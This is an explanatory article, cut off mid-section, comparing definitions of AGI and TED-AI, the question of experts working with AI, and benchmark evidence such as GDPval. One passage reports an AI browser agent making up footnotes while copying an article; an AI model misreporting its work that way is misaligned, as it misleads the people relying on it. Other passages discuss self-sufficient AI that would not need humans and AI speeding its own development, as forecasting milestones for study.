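# When will AI match human experts at intellectual work? Forecasts against unaided experts and against experts who use AI

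## What exactly do these forecasts predict?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will do intellectual work as well as skilled people. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish them, with dates ranging from the next few years into the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and partly because they often use the same words for different events.

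Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI about as versatile as a person. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term around 2007 to contrast with narrow systems, such as those that can only play chess. *AGI* (2025), a short overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes an older definition from a 1997 paper on international security, which covered AI usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Nobody has authority over the term, so a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it.

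### Tasks, experts and odds

A cognitive task is work that a person could do remotely with a computer and without physical labour, such as drafting a contract, debugging software or analysing trial results. Designing the wiring for a house is a cognitive task, but installing it is not.

An expert is someone skilled at the particular task. Todd prefers experts to people picked at random because employers fill most jobs with specialists, so beating a random adult at olympiad mathematics doesn't show that a system can beat the people a firm would hire to do mathematics. Skill still varies widely within a profession. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 on which, as Todd describes it, "competent" AGI beats the 50th percentile of skilled people, "expert" AGI beats the 90th, and superintelligent AI beats all of them.

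The forecast itself is a spread of probability over many years. It is usually summarized by its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, which doesn't show how wide the spread is. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and is well known for expecting early dates. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which his group, the AI Futures Project, calls TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI). His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. His 80% range, from his 10% point to his 90% point, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The range extends much further after the median than before it because the event cannot happen in the past but delays have no limit. Ord objects to quoting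 the median alone because almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand "between 3 and 5".

Surveys have to build a probability distribution over years from a few answers per person. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For each milestone, a respondent gave three year-and-probability pairs, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. The survey team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline year is where the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the median of the respondents' own 50% years.

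### Five definitions side by side

The survey by Grace and colleagues used a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of AGI that looks stricter. It reports on a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on forecasting questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives 59 responses from attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers wrote a third definition for the survey. OpenAI has had a one-line definition in its charter since 2018. The fifth definition has no forecast attached. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) because they wanted a test that anyone could run on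 an existing system.

| Milestone | Core wording | Cost limit | Able to do the work, or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Cheaper than human workers | Able: "feasibility, not adoption" |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", at 2025 performance, on "at least 90%" of the useful non-physical tasks | "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" | Commercially available |
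| AGI, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy" | Cheaper than human workers | Able: "feasibility, not adoption" |
| AGI, OpenAI charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | None stated | Not stated |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | None stated | Able |

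### Where the definitions part

**Which tasks.** HLMI covers every task, including physical work such as plumbing, and exempts only aspects of work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical work. The Summit's organisers counted roles across the whole 2025 economy, including builders and barbers, and several respondents wrote that this made their dates later. One estimated that it added one to three years and expected robots to be the bottleneck.

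Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the psychology of intelligence testing to score AI on ten broad abilities rather than on jobs. These include reasoning, mathematical ability, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with zero for long-term storage. The test deliberately leaves out specialised professional know-how, so a system could in principle score 100% and still be unable to do a tax lawyer's work.

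Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can move the forecast date by decades. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's 50% date for this was about 70 years later than for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents had just thought through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation look harder. They may also have pictured more physical work, or ignored the instruction to think about feasibility. A gap that large between two near-identical milestones is hard to interpret as a belief about technology, and it is a reason to distrust fine comparisons between surveys.

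**Which humans.** The lowest standard is a well-educated adult. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a higher one, a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, and TED-AI uses top experts. HLMI's "human workers" and OpenAI's "humans" could be anywhere in this range. The Forecasting Research Institute also fixes its standard at professionals' 2025 performance. Without a fixed year, the standard could rise over time, since people may get better at their jobs, partly by using AI. Whether the humans in the comparison may use AI is a separate and important choice.

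**What share.** The forecasts use terms such as "every", "virtually all", "over 90%" and "most", but they differ in what they count as well as in the share they require. The Forecasting Research Institute requires 90% of the non-physical tasks within every mainly non-physical occupation. The Summit's version requires more than 90% of roles to be fully automated. A system that did exactly 95% of every job would exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's share but fall short of the Summit's, because it would not have fully automated any role.

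In the discussion under his essay, Ord notes that a forecast for one popular milestone, the ability to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, depends on the hardest last 1%. People might keep some of those jobs for legal responsibility or personal relationships, reasons that have little to do with how capable the AI is. Looser wording avoids this problem but leaves more room for interpretation. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, observes that people interpret "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in wildly different ways.

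**Cost and speed.** Suppose a professional does a piece of work for $100. An AI that does it better for $400 meets the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit but not HLMI or the Summit's definition, which both require the machine to be cheaper than the person. OpenAI's charter and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition include no cost limit. Only Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, as one of their ten abilities, and by it they mean quick reading, typing and reaction times. None of the definitions in the table sets a deadline for finishing a whole project.

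**Capability and adoption.** A hospital may take years to adopt a system that could read its scans tomorrow. Forecasters were told to ignore that delay when predicting HLMI and the Summit's AGI. For the individual tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is slightly closer to actual use because AGI must be on sale, though nobody needs to have bought it. Its panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the outcome also depends on people's judgement.

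Other milestones depend on how AI is used as well as what it can do. METR lists two economic ones, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. Cotra proposes a "self-sufficient" AI population, meaning AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep making more AIs if every human died. Capable software would not meet this definition if people still ran the power stations. She considers the dependence on deployment a merit because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and someone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future. However, forecasting when such a milestone will be reached also requires predictions about firms, regulators and construction.

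### Grading AI by the expert's time

Human performance also depends on how long the human gets, so the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines AGI relative to a time limit. A *t*-AGI outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* to finish the work. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI can handle problem sets and most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI can review a scientific paper or develop a new app, and a one-month AGI can supervise large projects and make new scientific discoveries. Ngo argues that a one-year AGI would beat experts at nearly everything, because people can almost always break longer projects into parts that do not require knowledge of the whole project.

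He chose time as the measure for several reasons. Staying coherent over a long task is hard even for people. A long task also takes a language model further from anything in its training data, and training on long tasks uses more computing power and yields fewer examples per month.

The scale also covers groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which outdoes all of humanity working together for a year. He ignores how much computing power the AI may use because he thinks a system that can do a task at all will usually need only a negligible share of the world's computers. He also doubts that the exact level of expert matters much. The scale replaces a single yes-or-no question with a series of them, and each still depends on what counts as "most" experts and "most"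 tasks.

### One imagined system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system beats experts at 92% of computer tasks, costs eight times as much as they do, and cannot do physical work.

An AI that leaves some tasks and all physical work to people, and costs more than a person, fails every part of the definition of HLMI. It also fails the Summit's definition. One respondent there estimated that more than 10% of roles in the 2025 economy are manual or need a human-like body. If that is right, an AI that can only do computer work can't reach the Summit's threshold, however skilled it is.

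By the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the system falls short of AGI only on price, provided that it is on sale, beats the 90th-percentile professional and reaches at least 90% in each occupation. Its 92% average does not guarantee the last condition, because it could combine 99% in programming with 70% in social work. Its lack of hands does not matter. Cutting its price from eight times the human cost to five would make it AGI with no change in what it can do.

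OpenAI's wording gives no firm answer. If "most economically valuable work" means more than half of all work by value, the answer depends on how much of the economy runs on computers. Todd reads the charter as requiring that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and few would if it cost eight times the wage. If "outperform" refers only to quality, the answer could be yes. This ambiguity has already caused a public dispute. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical commentary relaying Axios's reporting, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman closed the September 2026 briefing on the GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era", but the launch materials did not show how the model met the charter's definition.

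Hendrycks and colleagues would have to run their tests on the system to judge it. They don't consider price or physical skill, but a system that succeeds at 92% of tasks might not get a full score on all ten abilities. It could, for example, do a lot of office work with a poor memory for new information. On Ngo's scale, the system is a *t*-AGI, where *t* is the length of the tasks that the 92% covers. If those tasks take an expert an hour, it is a one-hour AGI and may still fail at a month-long project.

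### Why the wording matters more as the date gets closer

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for it, but once they are in the haze they cannot agree on when they entered. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. She expected AI to become able to make some progress on AI research with no humans involved within the next couple of years, and thought that another couple of years might pass before AI labour mattered more to that research than human labour. Someone could fairly describe either event as AI taking over AI research, yet the second is about twice as far away. The same two-year gap would make little difference to a forecaster whose median is 30 years away.

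## Is the human expert allowed to use AI, and what changes if so?

Most of the definitions above compare AI with experts, professionals or workers without specifying whether those people may use AI. HLMI, for example, requires "unaided machines" but doesn't limit the human workers' tools. This omission mattered little when AI tools were weak. But a lawyer who drafts contracts with a capable AI system can be much harder to beat than the same lawyer without one, and she gets harder to beat each time the system improves.

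### Three possible opponents

Let A(t) be the best AI systems available at date *t*, working with no human help. Let H be an unaided expert, who may use search engines and ordinary software but no AI. H+A(s) is an expert who may use AI released up to a fixed date *s*, and H+A(t) is an expert who may use the same current AI that she is competing against. The plus sign means "working with", so the pair's result is not the sum of two scores. AI working alone can then face any of three opponents:

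- A(t) against H, an unaided expert
- A(t) against H+A(s), an expert with AI of a fixed date
- A(t) against H+A(t), an expert with current AI

An unaided expert is a nearly fixed standard, because human skill changes slowly. An expert using 2023 AI is a somewhat higher standard, but also nearly fixed. An expert using current AI improves whenever the AI does, so an AI system could get much better over a year without getting any closer to beating that expert.

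If the task, deadline and budget stay the same, access to AI never makes an expert worse, and newer AI helps her at least as much as older AI, then H ≤ H+A(s) ≤ H+A(t). An AI that beats an expert with current AI must then also beat one with older AI, and an AI that beats an expert with older AI must also beat an unaided expert. AI therefore must cross the thresholds in the order listed, though it could cross two of them at the same time.

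The assumption that AI never hurts is reasonable for experts who can tell when to ignore it, but real experts sometimes misjudge this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra described a randomised trial by METR in which software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. She did not expect that result to last. While it does, AI alone can outperform experts who use AI before it outperforms unaided experts, which is the reverse of the expected order. For example, if an expert scores 60 unaided and 55 with a distracting AI tool, an AI that scores 57 alone outperforms her only when she uses the tool. A study in which AI alone outperforms people with AI is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms unaided experts, unless some of the participants worked without it.

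### The option to defer

An expert with access to current AI can give it the whole task and submit the result. If handing over the task takes no time and costs nothing, she can always at least tie the AI, and she can do better if she knows something useful that it doesn't.

An expert who uses AI starts with the AI's own result, so AI working alone can beat her only if her involvement takes away more than it adds. She might overrule correct answers or delay the work while she reads and approves it. Her salary is also a cost, even if her judgement is perfect.

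A forecast of when AI will beat experts who use AI depends heavily on how the work is scored. For example, a translator might spend an hour checking a document that an AI translated in one minute, correcting two mistakes and introducing none. She and the AI together win if the judges look only at quality, but the AI alone might win with the worse translation if they also count her hour and her $80 fee. If only quality counts and the expert always knows when to defer to the AI, the AI alone will never beat the pair.

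The same is true in chess. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that a human-AI team can draw against a computer if the human defers to the AI on every move, but the human is then "pure deadweight".

### Greenblatt's fixed date

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt avoided the problem of deference by fixing the date of the AI that the expert can use. He proposed the term TED-AI, which Kokotajlo's group also uses, for the point at which human cognitive labour becomes obsolete. In his original definition, the AI must be strictly better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, finish them at least twice as fast, and cost no more than five times as much. If a leading expert needs ten hours and charges $2,000, the AI has to do better work in five hours or less, for no more than $10,000.

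According to a footnote, the experts may use only AI systems that were available by January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4. TED-AI is therefore a case of A(t) against H+A(s), where *s* is January 2023.

Greenblatt gives two reasons for the limit. Without it, a human might mostly or fully defer to the AI, and the test would compare the AI with itself. He also wants to avoid comparing AI with future people whose abilities depend heavily on AI. They would be a misleading standard for judging what an AI can do, and a hard one to reason about because nobody knows how capable they will be. He uses the same January 2023 baseline for a separate measure of how much AI speeds up the human labour in AI research.

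AI from January 2023 adds little to what a top expert can do, so TED-AI is close to a comparison with unaided experts. A later date would raise the standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition uses professionals' 2025 performance, which is probably a slightly higher standard in this respect because some professionals were already using better AI by then. A forecaster who moved the date forward every year would end up comparing AI with experts who use current AI, and would face the problem of deference that Greenblatt was trying to avoid.

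Greenblatt first required the AI to cost at most half as much as the expert, then noticed that this limit might never be met. Once AI beats top experts, employers will want fewer experts and more computing power, so wages should fall and computing prices should rise until employers have little reason to prefer one over the other. The factor of five allows for this. Alternatively, Greenblatt suggests estimating what wages and computing would have cost without AI's effect on either, and requiring the AI to cost at most half as much as the expert at those prices.

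One commenter on his proposal replied that people are hardly obsolete at a task they can do for a fifth of the price. The same commenter expected AI's abilities to be much more uneven than a person's, so by the time an AI is good enough and cheap enough at its worst task, it should be far superhuman at most others. If so, the name "TED-AI" is a little misleading, because the first one would be much more than an artificial expert.

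### Does knowing the job count?

The commenter's more serious objection was about knowledge that people gain only by doing a particular job. Engineers deep in the computer chip supply chain know a great deal about their own operations, but very little of it is written down where an AI could learn it. An AI might be able to take over such a job after a month of learning with the engineers' help, yet fail if it had to start alone. Read literally, the definition would then delay TED-AI until long after AI had overtaken people at all the most important tasks, because companies would work to automate those tasks first and many old jobs might not be worth automating.

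The commenter pointed to a possible remedy in Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might take over the economy. Davidson counts a task as "readily" automatable if organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year and would profit from doing so. The commenter thought a year was too long, because some of the milestones may be only months apart.

Greenblatt largely agreed. He replied that he now uses TED-AI to mean an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, setting aside narrow job-specific experience. He said this was closer to "readily automatable" and admitted that his original definition didn't specify it.

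The revision makes the predicted date earlier, because it removes one of the experts' biggest advantages. It also makes the date harder to verify, because people may disagree about what counts as narrow experience. A surgeon's knowledge of one hospital's booking system clearly counts, but an engineer's feel for why a certain kind of machine breaks could be either experience or skill. Greenblatt's reply also sets no limit on how long the AI may spend learning the job.

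Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an update to earlier forecasts, also tightens the definition of TED-AI in a footnote, because the AI Futures Project's wording may be weaker than the project intended. Under the tighter definition, the AI must be a better hire than the human expert in every reasonably important field of research and development, excluding physical work.

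### Removing a whole workforce

Cotra imagines that all the people in a sector stop working, or that all its AI disappears, and asks how much output would fall. She defines three thresholds in Planned Obsolescence.

A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming hasn't reached it, because yields would fall by 100% without people to operate the machines. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farmers and machines each need the other to be productive.

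AI reaches parity in a sector when losing the AIs would slow the sector down more than losing all the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, because their contribution no longer justifies the overhead of working with them or the cost of keeping them alive.

These thresholds are the earlier comparisons applied to a workforce. Let H be the output of a sector's people without AI, A the output of its AIs without people, and J the output of both together. Removing the people loses J − A. Removing the AIs loses J − H. At parity the second loss is larger:

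J − H > J − A, and therefore A > H

The joint output cancels out, so parity means that the AI workforce alone outproduces the human workforce alone. Supremacy means that the AI workforce alone outproduces humans and AI working together (A > J), so it is the comparison with people who have current AI. Adequacy only requires the AI workforce alone to produce something (A > 0).

In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt describes parity slightly differently, as the point where an organisation would do as well firing all its people as going back to AI from 2020. The human side is then people with 2020 AI, or H+A(2020), though in most fields this makes only a tiny difference. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone is a parity test for software engineering alone.

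Cotra had already used a threshold between parity and supremacy. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, she defined AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. In the notation above, A must be more than 75% of J. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and says it describes AI somewhat beyond parity.

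Passing Cotra's 25% test for full automation guarantees parity only if losing the AIs would reduce output by at least 25%. Suppose a shortage of computing power limits research so tightly that extra labour of any kind adds little. People and AIs together produce 100 units, while the people alone would produce 90 and the AIs alone 76. Firing the people would reduce output by 24%, which passes the test, but removing the AIs would reduce it by only 10%, so the company hasn't reached parity.

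Greenblatt uses a stricter test than parity for full automation, a slowdown of about 5%. He gives AI research a 30% chance of reaching parity by the end of 2028, and perhaps a 26% chance of passing the 5% test by then. The 5% test requires much more than parity, but someone who expects AI to improve very quickly once it reaches parity will expect it to pass the test soon afterwards.

### One example, eight verdicts

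Suppose an expert working alone produces 60 units of useful output a week. With AI from 2023 she produces 62, and with current AI she produces 80. The current AI produces 70 without her. Removing the expert from the pair therefore reduces output by 12.5%, from 80 to 70, while removing the AI reduces it by 25%, to 60.

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI against an unaided expert | 70 > 60 | AI wins |
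| AI against an expert with 2023 AI | 70 > 62 | AI wins |
| AI against an expert with current AI | 70 < 80 | AI loses |
| Adequacy | 70 > 0 | Passed |
| Parity | 25% > 12.5% | Passed |
| Full automation, 25% version | 12.5% < 25% | Passed |
| Full automation, 5% version | 12.5% > 5% | Not passed |
| Supremacy | 70 < 80 | Not passed |

It would be accurate to say that AI has overtaken this expert and fully automated her work. But her employer would still be wrong to replace her, unless she costs more than the ten extra units are worth.

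A year later, an improved AI produces 78 alone, and the expert using it produces 84. The AI's lead over the unaided expert has grown from 10 units to 18, but it hasn't passed the stricter test for full automation, because removing her would reduce output by about 7%. After another year, the AI produces 90 alone and the pair produces 88, because her checks delay more good work than they improve. The AI has now reached supremacy, two years after it had clearly beaten the unaided expert. If she had learned to stop checking, and her salary didn't count, the AI would only have tied with the pair.

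### Winning tasks and running a sector

To qualify as TED-AI, an AI has to beat the best person at virtually every cognitive task, so one important weakness is enough to disqualify it. Cotra's thresholds depend only on a sector's total output, and passing one kind of test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

A sector can reach parity while its AIs are worse than its people at much of the work. Cotra expects humans to still be better at many important subtasks when AI research first reaches parity. She writes that parity in AI research would amount to having millions of researchers instead of today's thousands. A million AI researchers could outproduce a few thousand people even if the best people were individually much better.

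On the other hand, an AI that wins nearly every task may be unable to run a sector. Suppose it is better than people at 95% of the tasks in a research laboratory but cannot recognise when an experiment has gone wrong. The laboratory would do very well with people there to catch the failures, but without them it might waste months building on a false result. Cotra thought in early 2026 that AI agents left alone at an AI company would probably have this sort of trouble, and that progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, though, and thought tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the research a little over several years.

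Even an AI that outperforms human experts at every task may fall short of supremacy, because there may not be enough computing power to use it for all of them. Suppose an AI is better than a bookkeeper at keeping accounts and better than a chemist at designing drugs, but a company has enough computing power for only one job. It should use the AI to design drugs and keep the bookkeeper, because replacing her would take the AI's time away from drug design and reduce total output. The commenter who raised the objection about job-specific knowledge similarly argued that AI labour might be so valuable elsewhere that it would be cheaper to let people keep doing some of their old work.

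Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose answers she found strange. Seven of the ten people on it expected AI that could do "everything humans can do" by 2030, but eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the tension, some of them switched to a much milder idea of AGI, so she was probably right to be suspicious of their answers. Still, the two answers aren't strictly contradictory. The number of jobs depends partly on whether people still add something to what AI produces, and they could still do so after AI can beat an unaided human at everything.

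Sector-wide tests are also harder to carry out. Researchers can give an expert and an AI the same task and compare the results, but no AI company will dismiss its technical staff to run a test. Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. The results also depend on how long whoever remains has to reorganise. Greenblatt's version of parity in industry and war allows a short period to repurpose robots and factories, with no further progress in AI during that time.

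### Cotra's own dates

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that TED-AI would probably arrive in the early 2030s. She described it much as Greenblatt does, but without his limits on speed and cost. On Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she described it as AI that beats the world's leading expert in any domain in a comparable time and at a comparable cost, and named Einstein as the standard in physics. She did not include Greenblatt's requirement of double speed. She did not specify in either description which AI the experts may use, but Einstein had none, so her date is best read as a forecast about unaided experts.

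Her 2026 estimates for adequacy, parity and supremacy cover AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. The medians in the table are the ones Greenblatt quotes in Redwood Research's post, and the other entries follow the order and spacing she describes on Planned Obsolescence.

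| Milestone | If all the people stopped working | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Some progress would continue | In the next couple of years, if it hasn't happened already |
| AI research parity | Progress would slow less than if the AIs disappeared | Median early 2030 |
| AI research supremacy | Progress would speed up | Within a year of research parity |
| AI production adequacy | Some production would continue | After research supremacy |
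| AI production parity | Production would fall less than if the AIs disappeared | Median mid-2032 |
| AI production supremacy | Production would rise | After production parity, with wider use of AI and more robots |

Cotra expects the step from research to production to be short, because the AIs that emerge from automated research would need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining and making semiconductors. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

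AI production adequacy is close to the "self-sufficient" AI population that Cotra proposed as a milestone in January. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates that forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes it might never come true.

On Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that by the end of 2026 there was a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated (using her 25% threshold), a 5% chance of TED-AI and a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI.

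Subtracting one median from another overstates the wait between two milestones, as Greenblatt explains. Cotra's medians for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, for example, but that doesn't mean she expects the second to follow the first by that long. Suppose research parity has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the further step to production parity independently has the same odds. The median for each step is two years. But both steps take two years in only 36% of cases, so the median for reaching production parity is twelve years from now. Subtracting the medians gives a gap of ten years, although the typical gap is two.

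The effect is large in Greenblatt's own forecasts. His medians are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for his version of production parity, which also includes winning wars. His median for TED-AI is about 3.5 years after his median for research parity. But if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in about 1.75 years. This gap is shorter partly because he thinks an early arrival would also mean faster progress afterwards.

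In February 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". Late in the year METR, where she now works, finished an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic had set itself a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it.

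A speed-up of this kind shows how much people gain from AI, but a parity test also needs the pace AIs could sustain on their own. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. If the contributions add up, losing that help would slow work from 2 to about 1.2 times the earlier pace, a fall of 40%. For Anthropic to have reached parity, the AIs would have to sustain a pace above 1.2 on their own. That threshold would be somewhat lower in practice, because the earlier pace already included some help from AI.

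According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR found that AI still could not make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model. That would be strong evidence against parity. It leaves adequacy open, since adequacy requires only that research continue to progress at all without people.

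## How close is AI today to experts working without it?

On office tasks that take a few hours and come with clear instructions, the best AI systems now beat experienced professionals more often than they lose. They also seem to forecast about as accurately as very good human forecasters. But they fail at most whole freelance projects, and in the summer of 2026 they could not turn a research question into a publishable paper.

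The AI worked alone in all of these results. Some tests compare its output with a professional's finished work, while others check it against a list of requirements. Few make clear whether the humans could use AI.

### Office work

The best-known test of office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client. The AI gets a spreadsheet of prices and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

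The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, half of which take five hours or less, though the longest takes 100 hours.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request and two or more unlabelled responses, which they ranked, spending over an hour on each comparison. Style could still reveal where a response came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

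Patwardhan and colleagues call the humans "unaided experts" when estimating how much time AI could save. But they mention no ban on AI tools in describing how they recruited the experts and collected the tasks. The experts did the work in 2025 or earlier, so at worst this is a comparison with experts who had 2025 AI.

In September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for that model in April and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

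These are the newest scores that include a human comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch page for the next models, instead lists ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA ranks models only against each other, so it cannot show how they compare with people. OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, a follow-up with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, beat its predecessor on GDPval v2 by 6.2 points, but gives neither model's score.

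Counting ties as successes slightly overstates the AI's performance. If an AI and an expert were equally good and tied 20% of the time, each would win 40%, and the AI's "wins or ties" score would be 60%. But GPT-5.2 at its highest setting won 50% of comparisons, tied 21% and lost 29%, so it was already past parity. By April, graders preferred the expert's work to GPT-5.5's only about 15% of the time.

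That comparison is with one experienced professional per task, so it doesn't show that AI beats the best people in each field, as TED-AI would have to. A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and these experts most often judged its work usable but weaker. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, that is nearly 2% of all tasks.

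### Parity without much economic effect

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that GDPval had failed as an early indicator of automation, because GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it while AI's effects on the economy remained "muted". It attributed this failure to researchers' need for tests they can run quickly and regularly, which favours "clean", self-contained tasks over the messy ones found in real jobs.

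GDPval acknowledges much of this. Its requests include everything the AI needs to know, and it leaves out work that depends on talking to people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. GDPval also tested GPT-5 on requests cut to 42% of their original length, without details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the context.

The economic part of Epoch's argument is weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that firms took years or decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. We should therefore expect only a small economic effect within months of parity, even if the test were perfect. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, also expected AI to change workers' mix of tasks more than replace them. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, he described its economic value "as a complement to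 workers".

Failures on messier tasks are better evidence. The Epoch newsletter describes a test of AI on three tasks from Epoch's own work. One was copying a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes the newsletter's author about two hours. OpenAI's browser agent moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. The test was in early 2026, and agents have improved since.

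A newer test supports a similar conclusion about finance and law. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a summary for business readers, describes GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In the finance example, the AI must find the facts for a private equity deal among about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, and the best overall score across eleven fields was 12%. This is a secondhand account, and the models' safety filters lowered some scores in other fields, such as biology. Still, the gap between 12% and 85% is hard to explain unless finding the relevant information is a large part of the difficulty.

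### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to grade because outcomes show who was right. In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events, where past frequencies help less.

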